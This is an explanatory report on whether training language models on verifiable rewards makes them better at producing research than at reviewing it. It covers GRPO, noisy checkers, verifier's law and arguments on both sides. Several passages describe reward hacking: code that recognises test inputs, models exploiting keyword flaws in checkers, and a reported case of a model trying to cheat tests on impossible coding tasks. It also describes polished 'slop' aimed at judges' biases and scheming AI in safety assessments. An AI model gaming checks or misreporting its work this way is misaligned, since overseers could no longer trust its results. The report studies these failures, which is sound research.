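# Does training AI on verifiable rewards favor producing research over judging it?

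## What training on verifiable rewards is, and what reviewing research involves

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts with a computer program, and making the successful ones more likely. It works on tasks where a machine can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers, code that has to pass tests, and formal proofs. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is one of the main reasons language models have become much better at mathematics and programming since late 2024.

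Research includes many tasks like these, but it also includes reviewing, which means reading a finished or proposed study and deciding whether it is sound and whether it matters. No program makes that judgment, so some researchers expect AI to become good at producing research well before it becomes good at judging it. Others expect the reverse, or think that producing versus reviewing is the wrong distinction. Which view is right depends on details of the training method and of the reviewer's work.

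### The training loop

A training run repeats one cycle thousands of times. The model receives a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer the developers have stored, and writes several separate attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) partly at random, so some may reach the right answer while others go wrong. A verifier, meaning whatever scores the attempts, then compares each result with the stored answer and returns a number called the reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Finally, an update changes the model's weights so that attempts like those that scored well become more likely.

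How hard the update pushes depends on how an attempt did compared with the others at the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a recipe called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many later projects share. It gives each attempt an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and the group is the set of attempts at one prompt. Suppose 2 attempts in a group of 8 pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, with a third as much weight on each failure as on each pass. If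 only 1 attempt in 8 passed, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a success gets more weight when successes are rarer. The advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives failures −1 instead of 0, and the advantages are the same.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when a solution reaches the right answer despite a false step, the update reinforces that step too. Scoring each step separately would help, but Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, call assessing single steps reliably an open challenge, and most systems score only the final answer.

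A cap on each update keeps training stable. Usually, raising a token's probability by more than 20% of its old value brings no further benefit. The DAPO team noticed that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while for a token already at 0.9 the cap is above 1 and has no effect. They loosened the upper cap to 28% to give unlikely tokens more room.

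The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes. All the rewards equal the mean, so the numerator is zero for every attempt. The standard deviation is also zero, which would mean dividing zero by zero, so Su and colleagues set the advantages to zero. The update responds only to differences within the group, so it can't use what a human tutor might learn about a student from eight wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a uniform group contributes next to nothing, however many of its attempts were wrong.

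Such groups are common at both ends of the difficulty range. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups of 16. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one pass and one failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the chance of success. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01. The DAPO team discarded uniform groups and kept sampling until the batch was full, which raised their model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding groups biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, and its method instead makes extra attempts at the hard ones. Even with either remedy, RLVR needs both a working check and a model that already succeeds occasionally, so a model would learn nothing from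 a research problem far beyond its ability, even if the check were perfect.

### What the checks leave unchecked

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with an answer key. DeepSeek's researchers told their model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could find it. Developers sometimes rewrite problems so that a rule can check the answers. When an original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the DAPO team had a language model rewrite the question to ask for a + b + c, an integer, which is easier to parse correctly. Su and colleagues looked at real mathematics exams and found that only 60.3% of the reference answers were single numbers or expressions that a rule could check with relative ease. Across many subjects, the share fell to 45.4%. Even when the final answer matches, the reasoning before it may be wrong or may not support the answer, because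 the rule doesn't check it.

For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. They don't cover inputs that nobody thought to include, and they don't check whether the code is secure, whether another programmer could maintain it, or whether it solves the problem the user had in mind. A model can even pass by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

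Lean is much stricter. It is a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a formal proof, so a proof with a false step is rejected even if its conclusion is correct. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the idea behind it. A slightly wrong definition can make the formal version of a hard conjecture trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of that trivial version. It also doesn't assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

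These gaps occur together in longer tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports that training on long, multi-step tasks tends to stall or collapse because the rewards are sparse and hard to verify. In one of its examples, a system learns to look things up in a stored copy of the web. The check may accurately record what the system did and still reward it for confidently retrieving an outdated fact. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) liken the usual reward to a single dot at the end of the reasoning. They note that open-ended writing has no unambiguous right answer to check against, and that a good piece has to meet several requirements at once.

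### From a named method to common practice

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name in November 2024 for the last stage of its training recipe. The standard method until then was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns from people's preferences and then scores the outputs. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct result and nothing otherwise. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with a constraint that a program could test. They credited earlier work that had done the same for mathematics alone. Their update rule was older than the group formula above. The gains were modest and limited to some tasks. Their smaller model's score on grade-school maths problems rose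 from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 what the method could do at scale. The company's researchers took a model straight from pretraining, gave it no worked solutions to imitate, and ran the loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Rules scored the attempts, about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also wrote longer responses and increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives, although nobody had trained it directly to do so. This self-verification, in which a model assesses whether its own answer is correct, is an early hint that training a model to produce may also teach it something about checking.

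The same researchers kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen models find ways to exploit them in long training runs. They did use one to make the final system more helpful in general conversation, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. They also wrote that dependable rewards are hard to construct for some tasks, such as writing. A version of the work appeared in the journal *Nature* that September, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives a plain account of it.

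By 2026 RLVR was common practice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports, call post-training, the stage that includes RLVR, a primary driver of recent progress in reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) had already listed systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that use reinforcement learning for their reasoning. In October 2026 the makers of Xiaomi's MiMo models released a set of training environments, each pairing tasks with a verifier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls these environments a basic requirement for further progress. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe such environments as central to how the leading laboratories train models, and cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within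 a year.

It is harder to say how large a part RLVR plays in any given commercial model, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still go through a great deal of training on human feedback. So when a current model is strong at producing research and weak at judging it, or the reverse, RLVR is one of several possible causes.

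### The four jobs of reviewing

"Reviewing" covers several tasks, and a machine could score some of them much more fully than others. An invented paper, "Text reminders raise vaccination attendance by 20%", illustrates this. The study covered two clinics for one month. Clinic A sent patients a text message the day before their appointment, and 138 of 200 turned up. Clinic B sent nothing, and 120 of 200 turned up. A line in the methods section mentions that Clinic A began opening on Saturdays that month. The paper describes the study as the first of its kind, includes a script that reproduces the attendance counts, and asks for money to run one of three follow-up studies.

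Part of a reviewer's job is finding errors. Attendance was 69% in one clinic and 60% in the other, a difference of 9 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms, so the 20% in the title is wrong. The paper's script runs without errors and would pass a test that compared its output with the counts, because the mistake was made afterwards. Recomputing a percentage is close to the tasks on which RLVR works well. But a reviewer gets a whole paper, with no indication of where the errors are or whether there are any. Others can usually confirm an error once she points it out, but it is harder to confirm that she has found them all.

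Then she has to test whether the evidence supports the claims, and here the paper has more serious problems. Saturday opening might account for the entire difference, and so might the differences between the two clinics' patients. Chance could also explain it, because with 200 people on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap runs from just below zero to about 18 points. None of these problems involves a false number, so the reviewer finds them by imagining other ways the same figures could have come about. Two competent reviewers may disagree on whether the flaws justify rejecting the paper or call for a more cautious title.

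To judge novelty and importance, the reviewer has to look beyond the paper. She can partly check its claim to be first by searching the literature, where she will find that clinics have been trying out appointment reminders for years. Importance is harder to judge. A reliable 9-point effect from a message that costs almost nothing could be worth more than a brilliant result about a rare condition, or it could be useless if most clinics already send reminders. The answer depends on what people value and on what happens later, and the feedback may take a decade.

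The remaining job is choosing between proposals. The committee can pay for one of three follow-ups: repeating the study in 20 clinics with patients assigned to reminders at random, comparing five wordings of the message, or building an app for rebooking missed appointments. The randomized study looks like the best choice, because the other two assume an effect that nobody has established. But the committee has no results to check when it chooses, and the rejected proposals will never produce any, so it won't find out what it gave up. A researcher deciding which experiment to run next faces the same problem. Both choices require research judgment, the ability to tell which questions, methods and results are sound and worth having, which is as much a part of producing research as of reviewing it.

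RLVR's automatic checks can cover part of the first job and the literature search in the third, but very little of the rest. This matters if AI improves fastest where checking is easy, a claim known as verifier's law. Developers can also use a second language model's scores as the reward, but the model being trained may learn to exploit that judge, a problem DeepSeek's researchers ran into.

### The generation-verification gap

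People can often recognize good work that they could not have done themselves. For language models, the generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognizes correct answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) defines it for a model that answers a set of questions and then judges its own answers. The gap is the share of its judgments that are correct (its verification score) minus the share of its answers that are correct (its generation score).

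Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly. Shown its answers again, it accepts 90% of the right ones and rejects 65% of the wrong ones. Its verification score is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75, so the gap between checking and answering is 35 points. But a model that called every answer wrong would score 60% on the same set. When Davidson and colleagues measure how well a model checks answers that users propose, they correct for this by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives the more common verdict. If only one answer in ten is wrong, a checker has to score above 90% to be of any use. Similarly, a reviewer of mostly sound papers has to do better than someone who accepts every paper.

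Davidson and colleagues also separate three kinds of gap. The factual gap is the difference between recalling that Paris is the capital of France and confirming it when asked. The computational gap arises in problems where checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with sudoku. Davidson and colleagues trace it to the distinction between the complexity classes P and NP, which most experts believe are different, though nobody has proved it. The aesthetic gap is the ability to recognize excellent prose without being able to write it, and it is hard to measure objectively. Their experiments cover only the factual gap. They trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The training used ordinary sentences and no rewards, so the results don't show how RLVR affects the gap.

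The reviewer's tasks don't fit neatly into these kinds. Spotting the wrong percentage is computational, while judging which question deserves the money looks more like the aesthetic kind. A large gap on maths problems is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to review a paper.

### The question of order

Will AI be able to produce research before it can reliably review it? Producing research means getting from a problem to a result that experts would accept as a contribution. Reviewing it reliably means doing the four jobs well enough that people can act on the verdict without redoing the work. Reviewing could come first, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than finding one (the generation-verification gap). But producing could come first, because RLVR rewards finished answers, code and proofs. The question is about what AI systems can do, not how many papers journals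 and funders can handle. Even if we knew which ability came first, we would still have to find out whether RLVR was the reason.

Whether AI first becomes good at producing research or at reviewing it determines who does the checking. If production comes first, people will have to do this slow, expensive work, and papers and proofs can multiply much faster than they can check them. Errors they miss will end up in later studies and in the text used to train later models. These errors are most dangerous in AI safety research, where a flawed argument that a system is safe could persuade someone to release it. If reviewing comes first, or keeps pace, AI systems can discard much of their own bad work before a person has to read it. A good AI reviewer could also supply the reward now missing for hard-to-check tasks, and so help train systems that produce better research. Laboratories that want reliable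 reviewing to come first can influence the order to some extent by putting more effort into it.

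## The case that production will outrun reviewing

People who expect AI to produce research before it can reliably review it start from RLVR's need for a cheap, reliable check. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. Training improves an ability fastest when a program can score it cheaply and reliably.
2. A program can score much of the work of producing research: whether code passes its tests, whether a proof compiles, whether a new method beats the old one on a benchmark.
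3. No program can score most of the work of reviewing: whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the result matters, which project deserves the money.
4. What a model learns from the scored work carries over to the unscored work only in part, and too little to make up the difference.
5. So AI systems improve faster at producing research than at reviewing it, and sooner or later production pulls ahead.

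This argument combines steps from several writers. Most of them were addressing other questions, such as whether AI can safely take over research on its own safety, and none of those discussed below claims outright that AI will produce research before it can review it. The argument is also about how fast each ability improves. A model may start out better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, and even if its ability to produce them improves faster, it will take time to catch up.

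The argument depends most on Step 4. Even if Steps 1 to 3 are true, the conclusion could be false, because a model that has written thousands of programs and proofs may have become a decent critic by doing so. Human researchers learn to referee partly by doing research, so the same could be true of language models, and experiments can test whether it is. Step 3 could also fail, since somebody may yet find an easy way to score judgment. Step 2 has a weakness too, because producing research includes choosing what to work on, and no program scores that choice.

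### Verifier's law

Step 1 is called verifier's law. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

The law is based on the observation that some tasks, like sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei doesn't discuss reviewing research, but these last two examples come closest to it, since a referee's job is largely to check other people's statements and hypotheses.

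He gives five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- **Fast checks:** a solution takes a few seconds to verify.
- **Checks in bulk:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Graded reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

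Developers can often create these conditions by doing some work in advance. Reading a stranger's code to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written a good set of tests, each further check takes almost no effort. Wei highlights Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, meets all five conditions.

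The training loop supports the law better than the benchmark record does. With a fast, accurate check, a model can go through millions of scored attempts, as DeepSeek-R1 did, and no panel of experts could score that many research papers. As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so hardly anyone was measuring progress on hard-to-check tasks. The record therefore can't show that AI improves more slowly on them.

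The table below applies the five conditions to two production tasks, two reviewing tasks, and choosing a research direction, which belongs to both groups. The scores are this report's, not Wei's.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast checks | Checks in bulk | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a test suite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: bad code can pass | Partly: share of tests passed |
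| Writing a Lean proof | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes for the formal statement, no for the idea behind it | No: it compiles or it doesn't |
| Finding a planted error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a real error that nobody planted counts as a false alarm | Yes: share of errors found |
| Judging importance | No | No: it can take years | Only with stand-ins such as citation counts | No | Partly: people can rank papers |
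| Choosing a research direction | No | No: months or years | No: somebody has to carry out each project | No: rejected projects yield no results | Partly: people can rank proposals |

Even the tasks best suited to verifiable rewards have unreliable checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checks in RLVR. One of those studies used an automated attacker on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and found a known-wrong repair that still passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Code that passes because it works can also be hard to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that could not easily be used as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. In formal proofs, the weak point is the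 statement being proved. An audit of five benchmarks in Gupta and Joshi's survey reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were meaningless to prove and others that were impossible to prove.

Finding a planted error is a reviewing task, and it works about as well as the test suite as a source of verifiable rewards. A developer takes a sound paper, changes one number or one inference, and rewards the model for locating the change. With the vaccination paper, she could start from a correct title and change 15% to 20%. She could also add the line about Saturday opening, but a model that instead objected to comparing two different clinics would be right and would get no reward. So step 3 applies only to *most* of reviewing. It holds up well for judging importance and choosing a direction, because there is no agreed answer for a program to compare against.

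### What noise costs

A check can err by accepting bad work (a false positive) or by rejecting good work (a false negative). When the errors are random, their combined effect on training comes down to one number:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

Suppose a check accepts 20% of bad attempts and rejects 30% of good ones. Good attempts then receive an average reward of 0.7 and bad ones 0.2. The model learns from the difference, called J, which is 0.5 here and would be 1 with a perfect check. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to predict that training improves the model when J is above 0, teaches it nothing at 0 and makes it worse below 0. Above 0, random noise mainly slows training and leaves final performance about the same. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the boundary between improving and getting worse was at J = 0, as predicted.

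This counts against the argument, because it suggests that a mediocre judge of research might be good enough to train on. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) offers some support. The best score on unit tests during training was 0.892 with 5% errors of each kind and 0.869 with 30%. This comparison makes the noisy check look slightly better than it is, because the best score was still 0.781 with 50% errors of each kind, where J is 0 and the check carries no information. Most of the score therefore can't have come from the check. Nearly all the figures also come from single runs.

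Random noise, then, doesn't rule out training on human judgments. It makes such training expensive, and the expense climbs steeply as the judgments approach a coin toss. A short calculation gives a sense of the scale. (It is the present author's own arithmetic.) Two raters compare the same two research proposals. Each picks the better one with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

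a = q² + (1 − q)²

which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)². Each rater errs in either direction with probability 1 − q, so J = 2q − 1. If noise shrinks a faint signal by a factor J and leaves the scatter around it unchanged, finding the signal takes 1/J² times as many labels. And 1/J² is 1/(2a − 1).

That formula needs only the rate of agreement, which researchers can measure without knowing who was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) report 53% agreement among experienced AI safety researchers comparing proposals, and 77% after discussion and heavy filtering. At 53%, the formula gives 1/0.06, so about 17 labels are needed to match one label that is always right. At 77%, it gives 1/0.54, or about 2 labels. These agreement rates correspond to accuracies of about 62% and 87%.

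The calculation assumes that one proposal really is better, that the raters are equally accurate, that their errors are independent, and that the labels are used to learn a faint pattern across many pairs. Equal accuracy is only roughly true here, because the 77% figure compares raters who felt sure of their choice with others who may not have. The estimate of 17 labels is also uncertain, because the 53% agreement behind it comes from 370 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least 5 points either way. At 58% agreement, about 6 labels would be enough, and at 50% no number would be. The estimate of 2 labels leaves out most of the judgments, which had to be discarded before agreement reached 77%.

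The most important assumption is that errors are independent. Raters who share a bias agree more often without being right more often, and collecting more labels from them repeats the same mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that noise in practice is often systematic rather than purely random, and systematic errors can do much more harm than slowing training.

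Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They took a perfect checker, built one flaw into it at a time and trained small models against it. Random errors only delayed learning. So did a rule that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Flaws that let wrong answers through did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the models learned to give close answers, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, which left almost nothing to learn from. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", training stalled at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker, in the figures that Gupta and Joshi quote. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, with the model writing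 Python-like code and making up its output.

These results could not have been predicted from the checker's error rate at the start, which can be very low even in a run that later collapses. A rare flaw is enough to cause a collapse if the model can find it and exploit it repeatedly. However, a keyword that fools an arithmetic checker is very different from an elegant story that sways a referee. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model use a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks are mathematical.

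### When people make the same mistakes

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research offers plenty of chances for shared mistakes. They examine a plan to have AI agents take over alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The agents would work toward an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next, more capable system isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

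They begin by separating crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone causes little trouble. It is hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus, for example, but people recognize one reliably and so can train a model to do the same. The more serious problem is tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

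Three such tasks matter most for a safety assessment. The first is deciding how much a result on something measurable, such as a test of honesty, reveals about how the system will behave when the stakes are high. The second is combining many findings into one estimate, and the third is choosing which lines of research deserve the effort. All three resemble the reviewer's jobs, especially testing whether the evidence supports the claim and choosing between proposals.

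The errors would go unnoticed partly because of how the models are trained. A model rewarded for human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that people catch, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model it is testing, and a reviewer wouldn't think to check for that. Some arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow. Agents also produce research in large volumes, and reviewers under pressure to get through it will catch fewer errors.

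Undetected errors then add up, because studies by similar agents tend to fail together. The agents share weights, training data and methods, and their human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system is safe, all relying on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, if each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong, the probability that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million if their errors are independent, but 1 in 5 if they are all wrong whenever the theory is wrong. A reviewer could assess each paper competently and still misjudge the combined evidence. Errors also spread when agents design new measures of safety, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that tries to improve its score on it.

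In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. If the 20-clinic trial finds no effect, that undermines the vaccination paper's claim, whatever its reviewers thought. Bowkis and colleagues grant that this process has worked well in physics and less well in psychology. They think alignment can't depend on it, because a mistake might come to light only after someone has released a dangerous system. Their conclusion is therefore strongest for safety research and much weaker for subjects where a failed experiment costs only money.

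Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without experiments of their own, and the errors they cite had all been caught. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to spot. They discuss reviewing more directly than the other writers who supply the argument's steps, but the reviewers they discuss are mostly people. They also count some production tasks as hard to supervise, since designing a measure or assembling an assessment is research. Their argument supports step 3 well but step 5 only in part, because the same flaws in human judgment would also hold back some of what AI produces.

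### Work that plays to its judges

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues that when work is hard to verify, the people evaluating it have systematic and predictable biases. Work that appeals to those biases will sometimes outscore good work, and reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common. He calls the result slop. His *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) describes how slop could get past a laboratory's own experts. It looks fine at first glance, and asking the AI to criticize its own proposal may not help, because finding an argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers is much easier than solving their problem.

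This can happen even with a decent judge. Suppose 30% of a model's papers are sound, 68% are plainly unsound, and 2% are unsound but polished in a way that appeals to the judge. She accepts 70% of the sound papers, 10% of the plainly unsound ones and 90% of the polished ones. She accepts only about 12% of the unsound papers overall, so J is about 0.58. If her errors were random, training would go well. But the polished papers earn the highest average reward, so each round of training makes them more common relative to the sound ones. If the model can produce either kind at will, the polished papers eventually make up nearly all of its output, and the judge accepts 90% of what she reads even though nearly all of it is unsound.

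Wentworth extrapolates from current AI, which does its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where verification is easiest. In his experience, the output gets worse as verification gets harder. He adds that the extrapolation makes much less sense for a future kind of AI that works differently. The mechanism also works only if appealing to a judge's biases is easier than doing good research. A judge who reruns the analysis or waits for a replication is harder to win over this way than one who only reads the paper.

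In his account, human researchers do the checking. He doesn't ask whether AI reviewers would improve more slowly than AI authors, but his mechanism is relevant to that question. If developers reward a model for reviews that people approve of, it may learn to write reviews that look thorough, with a confident tone and a long list of minor objections, but miss the flaw that invalidates the paper. Models trained to write papers have the same incentive to look good, but the result looks like success because a paper written to win experts' acceptance will often get it.

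### Skills that need practice

None of this matters much if AI systems gain judgment automatically as they gain other skills. Step 4 denies that they do, and *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to accept it. Reed disputes the belief that once AI can do AI research by itself, it will soon become superhuman at everything else. He argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, that practice needs real problems with real outcomes, and that AI companies lack these for most of what people do. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On this view, a system that improved itself against benchmarks inside a data center would seem to be approaching superintelligence while mostly getting better at benchmarks.

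Part of Reed's evidence is how developers spend their time. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says an engineer spends about a week on each one, trying to fix a failure they have seen in a leading model. Reed reasons that nobody would need to do this if skills spread easily from task to task. He also says the internet is full of writing *about* tasks but has few records of people doing them, with code the main exception. He says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but still isn't great at playing it. He compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

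Reed doesn't discuss peer review, which only looks like another exception. A referee's report is text, just as code is, but the text doesn't show whether the referee was right. A model can therefore read any number of opinions about papers and seldom learn which held up, whereas code can be tested by running it.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the essay. Reed warns that he makes bombastic claims, "often flippantly", and calls his claim about missing data partly a guess. A commenter raised grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalize after long training, so skills that have spread slowly up to now might later spread suddenly. The lack of feedback also limits much of production. An AI that can't test its drone designs has as much trouble designing drones as judging other people's designs, so on Reed's account production would pull ahead mainly in mathematics and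 computing. He also expects real-world use to supply the missing signal. If laboratories and journals used AI reviewers and recorded which verdicts later proved correct, models could practise reviewing, though collecting the results would take years.

The best-known counterexample to step 4 is that models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Some people conclude that training on a widening range of checkable tasks will eventually improve everything else. Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is easy to supervise. People can say which draft is better, and developers have trained on such feedback directly, which explains the improvement without any carry-over from checkable tasks. They add that both sides of the dispute face the same difficulty, because testing for carry-over means scoring the model on tasks that nobody can score reliably. They suggest two partial solutions.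 Researchers could use tasks that specialists can judge and non-specialists can't, with the specialists' verdict as the answer key. Or they could give a model research problems that people solved after its training data ends, so that only the researchers know the outcome.

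## The case that reviewing will keep up or come first

Recognizing good work is usually easier than producing it, so AI could start out so much better at reviewing research that reviewing stays ahead for years, even if training improves production faster. Three other arguments reach a similar conclusion. A model learning to solve long problems must judge its own unfinished attempts, so it practises judging too. A reviewer needs no laboratory and can learn from the records of earlier research. And AI companies need good judges to train models on tasks that have no automatic check, so they will pay for those judges. Each argument could be right even if the other three are wrong.

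### Recognizing good work is easier than making it

In December 2022 Jan Leike, who was then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, and that he expected this to be true of alignment research. He hoped to build an AI system that could do this research, so that people could evaluate its work instead of doing their own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the same reason for expecting a lot of leverage from automating parts of alignment research. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he extended the principle to academic research in general.

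One of his examples from computer science is the satisfiability problem, in which a computer must find settings for a set of yes-or-no variables that meet a long list of conditions. It can check a proposed answer by reading down the list once, but to find an answer with 100 variables, it may have to search among about 10³⁰ combinations. His more familiar examples include football fans, who can tell who is winning without being able to play, and people who compare phones they could never build.

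Leike's evidence from research itself comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference where separate committees judged the same papers. The committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12, about a hundredth of the effort.

Chance alone would produce most of the 77% agreement. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers at random, they will agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. The real committees got about two-fifths of the way from there to perfect agreement, and they may have agreed partly because they shared tastes. Leike calls evaluating research notoriously difficult. He claims only that evaluating a paper is easier than writing one when the task is to get into NeurIPS, which is a much narrower task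 than advancing knowledge.

Comparing hours also leaves out the years of training behind them. A referee can assess a paper in three hours because she has spent a long time learning the field, often by doing research in it. Cryptography is an extreme case. Designing AES, a standard method of encryption, probably took much less work than discovering all the attacks that a good cipher must resist, and nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. If most of the effort goes into learning how to evaluate, reviewing research may be no easier for an AI system to learn than producing it.

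Leike also argues that if good alignment proposals were as hard to recognize as to invent, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to find its own solution. That would be bad news even if AI did none of the research. But people may also be too easy to convince, since an informal argument with a hidden flaw can persuade a whole field.

The strong version of the claim that people can evaluate alignment research is that they can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike thinks this is unlikely, although he doesn't rule it out for the first systems that can do useful alignment research. He is more hopeful about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50%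 more flaws than they found unaided, on a task that wasn't hard for humans.

Rejecting good proposals does less harm than accepting bad ones, because an AI system can always produce more. Suppose it writes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are good. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones gets 16 good proposals and 49 bad ones. A stricter reviewer who accepts only half of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones gets 10 good proposals and about 1 bad one. To get 16 good ones, the stricter reviewer needs 1,600 proposals, which takes more computing time but little else. Reviewing could therefore become useful well before reviewers stopped rejecting good proposals, provided that they almost never accepted bad ones.

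### Problems that are harder to check than to solve

Satisfiability belongs to the class NP, which by definition contains only problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The comparison with computer science therefore shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Multiplying two large prime numbers is also easy, but it is very hard for someone who sees only the product to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

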